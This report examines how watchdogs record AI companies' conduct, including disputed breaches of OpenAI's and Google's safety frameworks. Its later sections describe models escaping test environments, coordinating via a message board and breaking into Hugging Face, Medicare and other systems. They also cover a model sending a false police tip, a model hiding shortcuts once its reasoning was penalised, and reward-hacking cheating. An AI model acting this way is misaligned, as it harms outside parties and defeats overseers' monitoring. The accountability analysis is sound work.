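The most detailed of these records are all about OpenAI, partly because more information about it is available. OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could impose conditions on its restructuring, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made internal documents and sworn testimony public. The lawyers who did the clause-by-clause review learned from that trial that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked to delay a model's release. They had no comparable source for other developers.

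A dossier on one company can follow a story closely and explain details of corporate structure that an industry-wide list would have to leave out. But someone who read only the dossiers would learn a lot about OpenAI's directors without learning anything about Meta's. Not For Private Gain avoids this one-sidedness in its account of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, noting that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The Report Card's safety entry discusses the same break-in without that comparison.

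Industry-wide records cover many companies but in little depth. The Seoul tracker assessed sixteen companies on the same five questions, including some that journalists rarely write about, but readers learn little about what happens inside a company from a grade on its published policy. Watchtower covers fewer developers in more depth. A new catalogue could sensibly assess every company on the same few questions and include longer entries only where the evidence supports them.

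### Which records have lapsed

| Record | Companies covered | Latest sign of upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch's integrity page | Several frontier developers | July 2024, when it opened |
| *Artificial Guarantees* | Anthropic and OpenAI | A mention of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Sixteen signatories | February 2025 |
| *The OpenAI Files* | OpenAI | 18 June 2025, the day it came out |
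| Watchtower | Major developers | 2026 |
| Not For Private Gain | OpenAI | September 2026 |
| *OpenAI Report Card* | OpenAI | Autumn 2026 |
| ConductAtlas | 59 AI platforms | Autumn 2026 |

*Artificial Guarantees* has lapsed. In September 2025 it still listed OpenAI's value as $80 billion, three months after the publishers of the Files had put it at $300 billion. AI Lab Watch's integrity page looks dormant. Stein-Perlman published eight newsletter posts between May and November 2024, none for the next five months, and then four more by June 2025, on test reports, a new scorecard, security and OpenAI's revised framework. None of those four titles mentions the integrity page, though Stein-Perlman may have edited it without announcing the changes.

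The Files and the Seoul tracker are one-off reports, so a lack of updates doesn't mean they are neglected. Both are clearly dated, and readers can see that the grades describe February 2025. But they still go out of date: the tracker's entry on xAI predates the company's fuller framework by six months, and the Files still describe OpenAI's restructuring as a plan.

OpenAI's restructuring shows what readers lose when nobody maintains an entry. ControlAI recorded that OpenAI was considering becoming a for-profit company, the Files recorded the revised plan, and the Report Card recorded how OpenAI behaved under the final agreement. Someone who finds only one of these records misses the other two stages. The newest needed an update within weeks, because Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. He alleged in California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company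 had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

The Midas Project has kept going the longest. In September 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, partly by failing to publish risk ratings that its framework requires. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

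### Pressure on the people who keep the records

A record that depends on one person stops when that person moves on, and it reflects what that person happens to hear. Stein-Perlman warned that living in the San Francisco Bay Area, among people especially aware of news about Anthropic, had affected the contents of the integrity page. An organisation can replace its staff, but it needs money. The Midas Project's phrase "donations from the public" could mean thousands of small gifts or one large one, so readers can't tell from it how badly losing a single donor would hurt the project. The Files state that their publishers took no funding or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI.

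Most of the compilers also want something from the companies or the government. The Midas Project says it documents backtracking on safety and then mobilises employees, customers and civil society until the company gives way. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that EyesOnOpenAI had argued for more than a year that OpenAI should have to hand its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. The coalition later asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. Because it opposed the deal, it has a reason to grade the results harshly. These motives don't make the entries false, and readers can check most of them through the links. Bias is more likely to show in what the compilers leave out, such as the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested. Not For Private Gain also has an agenda, but it includes the delays.

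Anyone who publishes accusations against rich companies also risks being sued for defamation. In the United States, a well-known executive who sues must prove that the publisher knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. In England, the publisher usually has to prove that the statement was true, so ControlAI is more exposed than the American groups, although a company suing there must show serious financial loss. The risk also depends heavily on wording. Quoting a company's own dated statements is among the safest forms of criticism, and the Files refer to "documented concerns". Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, went much further in the press release and accused Altman of repeatedly lying to board members. Defending that accusation in court may require evidence of what Altman knew at the time.

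News outlets that repeat a watchdog's claims also have to be careful. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) changed the headline of its story about the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model. The new headline made clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and Fortune also moved the company's denial higher in the story.

The most direct legal pressure so far came in 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including the Midas Project and Encode AI, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation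 and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk. The Midas Project and Encode AI both denied taking money from Musk.

Encode AI had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, so the question about funding was reasonable. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed the names of journalists and former staff to answer it. A small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to respond to such a demand even if a judge later narrows it, and a former employee thinking of calling the Midas Project now has to consider whether OpenAI will find out.

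## How can a breach be shown from a company's own documents?

The Midas Project built its allegations against OpenAI mostly by comparing documents that OpenAI had published. Anyone can do this without a leak or an insider, but the comparison is unsound if it relies on a rule that is no longer in force or overlooks one of a rule's conditions.

A careful comparison has five steps, illustrated here with Ferrant, the invented company that released its hospital model on 12 May with the tests on alarms half finished.

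1. Fix the text of the commitment as it stood on the day. The compiler saves the version of Ferrant's framework in force on 12 May and copies out the whole clause, with any definitions it depends on.
2. Fix what the company did. If Ferrant listed the unfinished tests in its system card, that list is better evidence than a newspaper's account of it.
3. Show that the commitment applied. Ferrant promised to finish its tests before any release, but it might call 12 May a trial at two hospitals.
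4. Seek a reply. The compiler sends Ferrant the clause and asks something specific, such as when the tests ended.
5. State what remains disputed, including any fact that only Ferrant could supply.

The third step is the hardest. A company rarely denies that it released a model on a given day, but it can often argue that its promise covered a different kind of model or a different risk. xAI did this when it said Grok Code Fast 1 was only for coding.

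### Why old versions matter

Companies rewrite their frameworks, and the differences between versions can determine whether a company committed a breach. OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework "a living document", and the AGORA archive still holds it. Critics in the 2026 disputes cited a later version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025.

In 2025, OpenAI split its single Model Autonomy category into three. Self-improvement became a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy, a model's ability to take a long series of actions without human direction, became a "research category", and OpenAI put off deciding how it should affect the rules for deployment. Judging a 2026 release by the 2023 text would therefore mean applying a rule that OpenAI had already replaced.

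Companies also revise system cards after publishing them. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised its alignment section six days later, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. OpenAI noted the edit in a change log, which is good practice, but a summary of an edit does not replace the earlier wording. A compiler needs a copy saved on launch day to show what the company told the public at the time.

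Software can save these pages automatically. ConductAtlas (2026) stores each version of a page with the time and a hash, a string of characters computed from the content. If anyone later alters the saved copy, the hash no longer matches. Software is much worse at identifying which changes matter. In August 2026, ConductAtlas reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the document the company wrote to satisfy SB 53 and European rules. The only change was a link to a featured article. The page had eight sentences, so the software was apparently monitoring the announcement, not the 20-page framework.

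Relying on summaries is also risky. The same framework has three tiers of risk and four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ConductAtlas' *Tiered Model Risk Classification System* describes it as having four tiers, and lists persuasion and autonomous replication among the risks. A compiler who trusted the summary could accuse OpenAI of omitting a tier it never promised.

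### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

The Preparedness Framework lists those safeguards in a table. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs security controls, and it needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. It also needs safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning widespread use by OpenAI's own staff. These safeguards protect against harmful actions by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research.

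The evidence that OpenAI lacked adequate misalignment safeguards comes from OpenAI itself. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of its models for five months, but only asynchronously, meaning that it reviewed the models' actions after the fact. OpenAI wrote in the system card that such monitoring does not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report would require. A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal assessment of whether its protections are adequate. The monitoring covered nearly all internal use of its coding models, which suggests that the deployment was large. OpenAI has not publicly cited the deployment's size as a defence.

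OpenAI relied on what it had intended its framework to require. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had intended to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

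The phrase "in conjunction with" also appears in the same row of the table, in the column that describes the risk, so OpenAI did not invent it after the event. There, OpenAI warned that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass technical safeguards might compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Since this is the only misalignment danger in the row, it would be natural to require protection only if the model had the autonomy to pose it. The heading above the safeguards also calls them "guidelines". Months before the dispute, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework's wording did not guarantee any safeguards.

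Still, the critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI limited the requirement to large internal deployments, and it could have added a condition about autonomy too. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy already calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any tracked category, so the cybersecurity requirement would add little if it also depended on autonomy.

Readings of the rule from before anyone had a stake in the answer can help show what it means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of High cyber capability. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, was more certain in 2026, saying that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

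Even on OpenAI's interpretation, the company needed grounds for thinking that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. The other results in the card point in both directions:

- In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 80% of scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI itself wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
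- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
- The security company Irregular gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them. In some of Irregular's tests it gave up or asked for hints, and the testers had to restart it.

Although OpenAI was uncertain about both capabilities, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, and as lacking autonomy because it had found no evidence of any. The Midas Project made a similar objection and argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

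There is a strong case that OpenAI departed from the text of its framework. The rule is specific, the company supplied the facts, and the only real dispute is over a condition that the requirement itself doesn't contain. The case that it broke SB 53 is weaker, because a court would have to decide how to read an unclear passage in a document the company wrote for itself, and might give some weight to what the company says it meant.

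No public ruling has settled the question. In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The issue returned in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for internal deployment.

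In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI described a new system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included a section on testing and monitoring models that its staff use. These later events don't prove a breach in February, because the Hugging Face incident involved different, experimental models, but they make it harder to dismiss the disputed safeguards as a technicality.

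### Deep Think and the evaluations nobody saw

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, a week after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning on which the standard model, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 31.1%.

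That looks like a material increase, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to Google because the obvious baseline for an updated Deep Think is the previous version, whose score Gallagher does not give. A gain on reasoning puzzles is also only indirect evidence that a model has become better at hacking or helping to make weapons. But the rule as quoted refers to performance in general, so Google would struggle to argue that it excludes a jump of this size.

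The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

If the second answer is true, Google may have kept its promise. In the words Gallagher quotes, Google commits to evaluating an updated model, but the Midas Project had asked about publishing the results. A compiler would need to find a separate promise to publish before treating the silence as a breach.

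A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, Google's first reply was wrong, and its customers had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google referred to tests of an older one. SB 53's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model might then have applied too. However, the inference is based on timing. The release shows that Google had a newer model almost ready on 12 February, but Deep Think could still have been running on the old one.

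The allegation that Google skipped required evaluations is weak, because Google says it carried them out and nobody has produced evidence that it did not. The complaint that outsiders could not check is much stronger. Google could settle most of the matter by stating which model powered Deep Think on 12 February and when it completed the additional evaluations. The latest development in Gallagher's account is the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a card for a later release cannot establish what Google had tested before the earlier one.

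Both the quotation from Google's framework and the company's replies come from the Midas Project, which is making the accusation. An entry on this case should quote Google's framework directly, from the version in force on 12 February, and include the full correspondence.

### The missing risk tiers

The September allegation against OpenAI concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May. Forlini reported that the framework committed the company to giving every new model a tier from one to three in each of four risk categories. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, three times.

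OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to estimating risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It sets none for harmful manipulation, where it describes the company's approach as "exploratory", so the lack of tiers there does not breach the commitment.

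The wording on publication is also loose. OpenAI documents the results of its risk assessments in a model report, and promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards "or in other reporting" when it launches a model. It never explicitly promises to publish the tier. The Midas Project's best argument is that OpenAI equates its model report with the transparency report that SB 53 requires companies to publish. If OpenAI assesses risks in tiers, and that report documents the results, the public should be able to see the tiers. This is a reasonable inference, but the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" lets OpenAI dispute it.

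OpenAI told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. This reply is partly persuasive for two of the categories, because the two frameworks define them in nearly the same way. In the newer document, Tier 3 for cyber offence covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold has almost identical wording, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, so a reader who compares the two documents can work out that Astra belongs in Tier 3. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons also matches the Preparedness Framework's High threshold.

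Loss-of-control tiers cannot be translated this way. They depend on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people or evade monitoring. The Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for this combination, so a rating under one framework cannot be used to work out the tier under the other. The alignment section of Astra's system card reports tests of whether the model misbehaves when given an opportunity, but a reader cannot tell from the results which tier OpenAI would choose. Although OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, it states in the same framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, so those estimates ought to appear somewhere.

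On cyber and biological risk, the allegation is mostly about labels. On loss of control it is more serious, but still weaker than the case over GPT-5.3-Codex because the commitment is so heavily qualified. Knowing whether OpenAI assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier, and if so which one and where it recorded the result, could resolve much of the dispute. If OpenAI assigned a tier but did not publish it, the dispute would be about disclosure. If it never assigned one, it would have to explain why doing so was not appropriate or practicable.

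The Critical rating may matter more than the missing tiers. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the threshold. On 18 August, it reported that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that many Astra workloads were still on hold. Some Astra training had continued under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then described preparations for release, including tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. These facts alone don't establish a breach. OpenAI would need to say whether it had specified the required safeguards and controls before it resumed work.

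California has since acted against OpenAI, but on a different legal basis. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company on the 30th, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state sued on 16 November, mainly over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

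The complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the case goes to trial, the court may examine records that outsiders comparing published documents cannot see. But it could decide the case without considering whether Astra needed a loss-of-control tier.

### When a company weakens its own rule

A company can also avoid a breach by changing the rule first. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy promised that if a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would put a matching safeguard in place or pause. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet the required standard, according to Gallagher. The policy was voluntary by then, since Anthropic had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53.

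Jared Kaplan's explanation was that Anthropic could not keep the promise alone while competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave a different reason, which Gallagher also quotes. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown while other companies kept building. Karnofsky said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he considered it real.

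If Karnofsky is right, a strict promise can distort the measurement that triggers it. This is a problem for finding breaches in published documents, because the method catches a company that reports a danger and then fails to act but misses one that avoids reporting the danger. OpenAI attracted the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation partly because it cautiously treated the model as High without definitive evidence. If it had announced that the model fell just short of High, the misalignment requirement would not have applied and the Midas Project would have had no breach to allege.

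Gallagher cites two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. On this view, Anthropic's reasons are sincere but don't matter, because a promise offers little protection if the company drops it when keeping it would reduce returns.

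Weakening a voluntary policy is not in itself a breach if the company may revise that policy. Anthropic published the new version of its policy and explained its reasons, which is roughly what the Seoul commitments ask of a company that changes its approach. People may have relied on the old version, including employees who joined because of it and legislators who decided that a light law would be enough. Weakening a rule shortly before it would require a pause can also have the same practical effect as breaking it. But treating a published and explained revision as a breach would give other companies a reason to keep an unworkable rule and quietly ignore it.

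Version 3.0 fits better in the separate list of risky decisions that no existing rule covers. The entry should quote the old and new wording with their dates, and give Kaplan's and Karnofsky's reasons beside the critics' objections.

Changing a rule is misconduct if the company breaks its own procedure for making changes, keeps advertising a promise it has withdrawn, or rewrites the rule to excuse something it has already done. OpenAI's procedure, for example, includes a promise to publish material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework, with its justification, within 30 days. OpenAI's note about GPT-5.3-Codex comes closer to excusing past conduct than anything Anthropic did, because OpenAI explained the autonomy condition in the same document in which it reported releasing a model without the safeguards. The note was a late clarification if OpenAI had always meant the rule that way;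 otherwise, OpenAI changed the rule after it had already applied. Dated drafts or internal guidance from before February 2026 could show which it was, but probably only OpenAI has them.

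## What do AI companies disclose about their own incidents?

Some of the best evidence about a company's conduct is in its own logs, and outsiders usually see it only if the company decides to publish. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each described failures in their own tests or training runs, including several that nobody outside had noticed. (Whether the law also required them to report these events is a separate question.)

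### The July break-ins

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had got into the systems while looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability.

In its short first account, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated" and credited its own security team with discovering the activity. A week later it added seven bullet points, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with the 23-page report that Hugging Face had just published. In this update, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the attack.

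OpenAI published its full account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The problems began in May, when models in training found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a group of models under test that were using an improvised message board. According to the technical report, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the models' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the models reached the internet again the next day.

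OpenAI mentioned none of these warnings in its July posts. It needed weeks to reconstruct the events, so the people writing on 21 July may not have known about every warning. But some of their colleagues had known about the June alert for more than three weeks.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the tests. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Meta disclosed a similar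 break-in by one of its models and said that Irregular had left the connection open, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. Irregular says it has resolved the problem.

Anthropic corrected its account on 9 September. Its first search had missed some test records that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

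Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends), because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. By September the company thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and regretted making such strong claims based on what the model wrote about itself. In one case, Anthropic had reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7 obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and it added in September that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

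Both companies' first accounts therefore made them look better than the later ones did. That doesn't show bad faith. Anthropic attributed the difference to its haste to disclose, and a company that waited for a complete investigation would leave other possible victims uninformed for longer. But an entry based on the first announcement will probably be too lenient, so a compiler should revisit it when the full report comes out.

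### Cases that took longer to come out

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

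OpenAI's security team had documented its agent's breach of Medicare by 12 August, after reviewing past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon, but the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. The public heard about it on 24 September from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

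The announcement came 97 days after the breach. The last 14 of those days followed OpenAI's email, so the Australian government shares responsibility for part of the delay. The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email are harder to excuse. On 28 July, in an update on Hugging Face, the company had promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

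On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while Anthropic was having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its form as though it might have information about a case. The site's records showed the tip as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

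Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In tests and in Anthropic's own work, Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data restricted by a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal tests.

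OpenAI began publishing shorter case reports about its agents. It released six in September and had published 19 in total by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June.

Google disclosed a training incident that involved no outside party. Developers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because it can reveal cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google published this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Although nobody was hurt, the disclosure is useful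 to other companies because a developer that unknowingly made the same mistake would see what looked like better behaviour.

| Event | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July, after earlier trouble from May | Early signs in late May; own role on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
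| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, with one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third parties' systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Not established | 7 October | 9 October |
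| Claude's other unintended actions on websites | Various | Various | By 9 October, for government agencies | 9 October |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Mostly May and June | Various | Various | By 16 October |
| Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning | During a training run | Not established | Not applicable | 13 October |

The date of discovery is the most valuable to a compiler and the hardest to get. A long gap between an event and its discovery suggests weak monitoring, while a long gap between discovery and notice means that somebody knew and waited. Anthropic did well on the second measure in July, taking three or four days to contact the organisations it could reach. Nobody can judge its speed in the case of the Philadelphia tip without knowing when staff discovered it.

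The date on which a company noticed an incident can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's staff saw models misusing an internal system in late May, saw it again on 27 June and repaired the damage on 5 July, but the company did not link its models to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. OpenAI said that the leaders handling the July outage had not understood the significance of the message board. An entry should give all these dates, because listing only 20 July would make OpenAI look prompt, while listing only late May would make it look as though it ignored an attack that had not yet happened.

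### What the model did and what the company decided

Press coverage of these events was mostly about models scheming, colluding and escaping. A catalogue of company conduct needs to cover the same events by recording what people at the company decided before, during and after them.

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose to run the test without the safeguards that surround its public models, for the good reason that safeguards can hide how capable a model is. But it also ran the test without the software that monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work. OpenAI later estimated that its current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Leaving out the monitoring is more open to criticism than removing the safeguards, because monitoring would not have stopped OpenAI from measuring the models'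 abilities.

The most important decisions during the event were the advice on 27 June to let the test continue and the resumption of testing on 7 July. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the 27 June advice, though it did so in one sentence of the technical report. The timeline in the blog post, which many more people will have read, omits the advice, skipping from 26 June to 4 July.

After the attack, OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection, told the public the next day, shut down the main model involved, and published a long report five weeks later. It also conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signs. A fair entry would record that OpenAI reacted slowly before the attack and quickly after it.

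The same questions lead to different conclusions about responsibility in other cases. In Anthropic's July incidents, the main failures were that neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked that the environment was offline before the tests or watched the logs during them. A further incident occurred when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, tested Claude Mythos 5. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as was standard in its hacking tests at the time, so AISI made the decision about containment. AISI disclosed the incident first, on 4 August, and Anthropic published its assessment in October.

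A developer trains its model and is therefore partly responsible for the model's behavior, so the conduct of the two can't be fully separated. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Google's accidental penalty is a clearer example because the company's error directly changed what the model revealed. Still, a training mistake that nobody knew about is not misconduct by itself. It would become misconduct if, for instance, staff saw the cheating increase and continued the training despite a rule that required them to stop.

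### Had the model already reached "Critical"?

OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of a model that reached the Critical level. Within days of the July disclosure, several critics argued that the model behind the attack had already reached it.

Fortune reported that models count as Critical in cybersecurity if they exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by themselves, or if they devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the model qualified on "a plain reading" because it had worked by itself over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI agreed that it seemed to qualify and asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating.

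Johnston also thought it unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face met the framework's description, "of all severity levels". This objection does not apply to the rule about new kinds of attack, which looks closer to what happened. OpenAI could still argue that the strategy was not really new or that the target was not well defended. Its spokesperson did not answer the question and said the company would publish its findings after a thorough review.

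Even if the critics are right about the model's abilities, to show a breach they would also need to know when OpenAI had enough evidence to see that the model was Critical, and what it did from then on. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the model's family, except for one copy that it found and shut down on 29 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. For that model, OpenAI did roughly what a Critical rating would have required, though it did not announce one.

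The weeks before the attack are a more serious problem for OpenAI. By 27 June, models under test had taken control of part of an internal system. OpenAI's account of that day covers only the alert, the investigation and the advice to let the test run. It doesn't mention whether anyone at the company asked if one of the models was approaching Critical. If anyone did, there should be a record of the answer. On 28 July, OpenAI promised to review the matter under the Preparedness Framework once its investigation was complete. Its blog post of 26 August gives no rating for the model.

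An entry on this dispute should therefore separate the claim that the model was Critical from the claim that OpenAI broke its promise to halt. The facts OpenAI published give good support to the first claim. The second has much less support and depends on internal assessments that only the company can produce.

### What evaluators inside the companies may publish

Outside evaluators with access to a company's staff and records could settle questions like these, but they can add to the public record only what they are allowed to publish.

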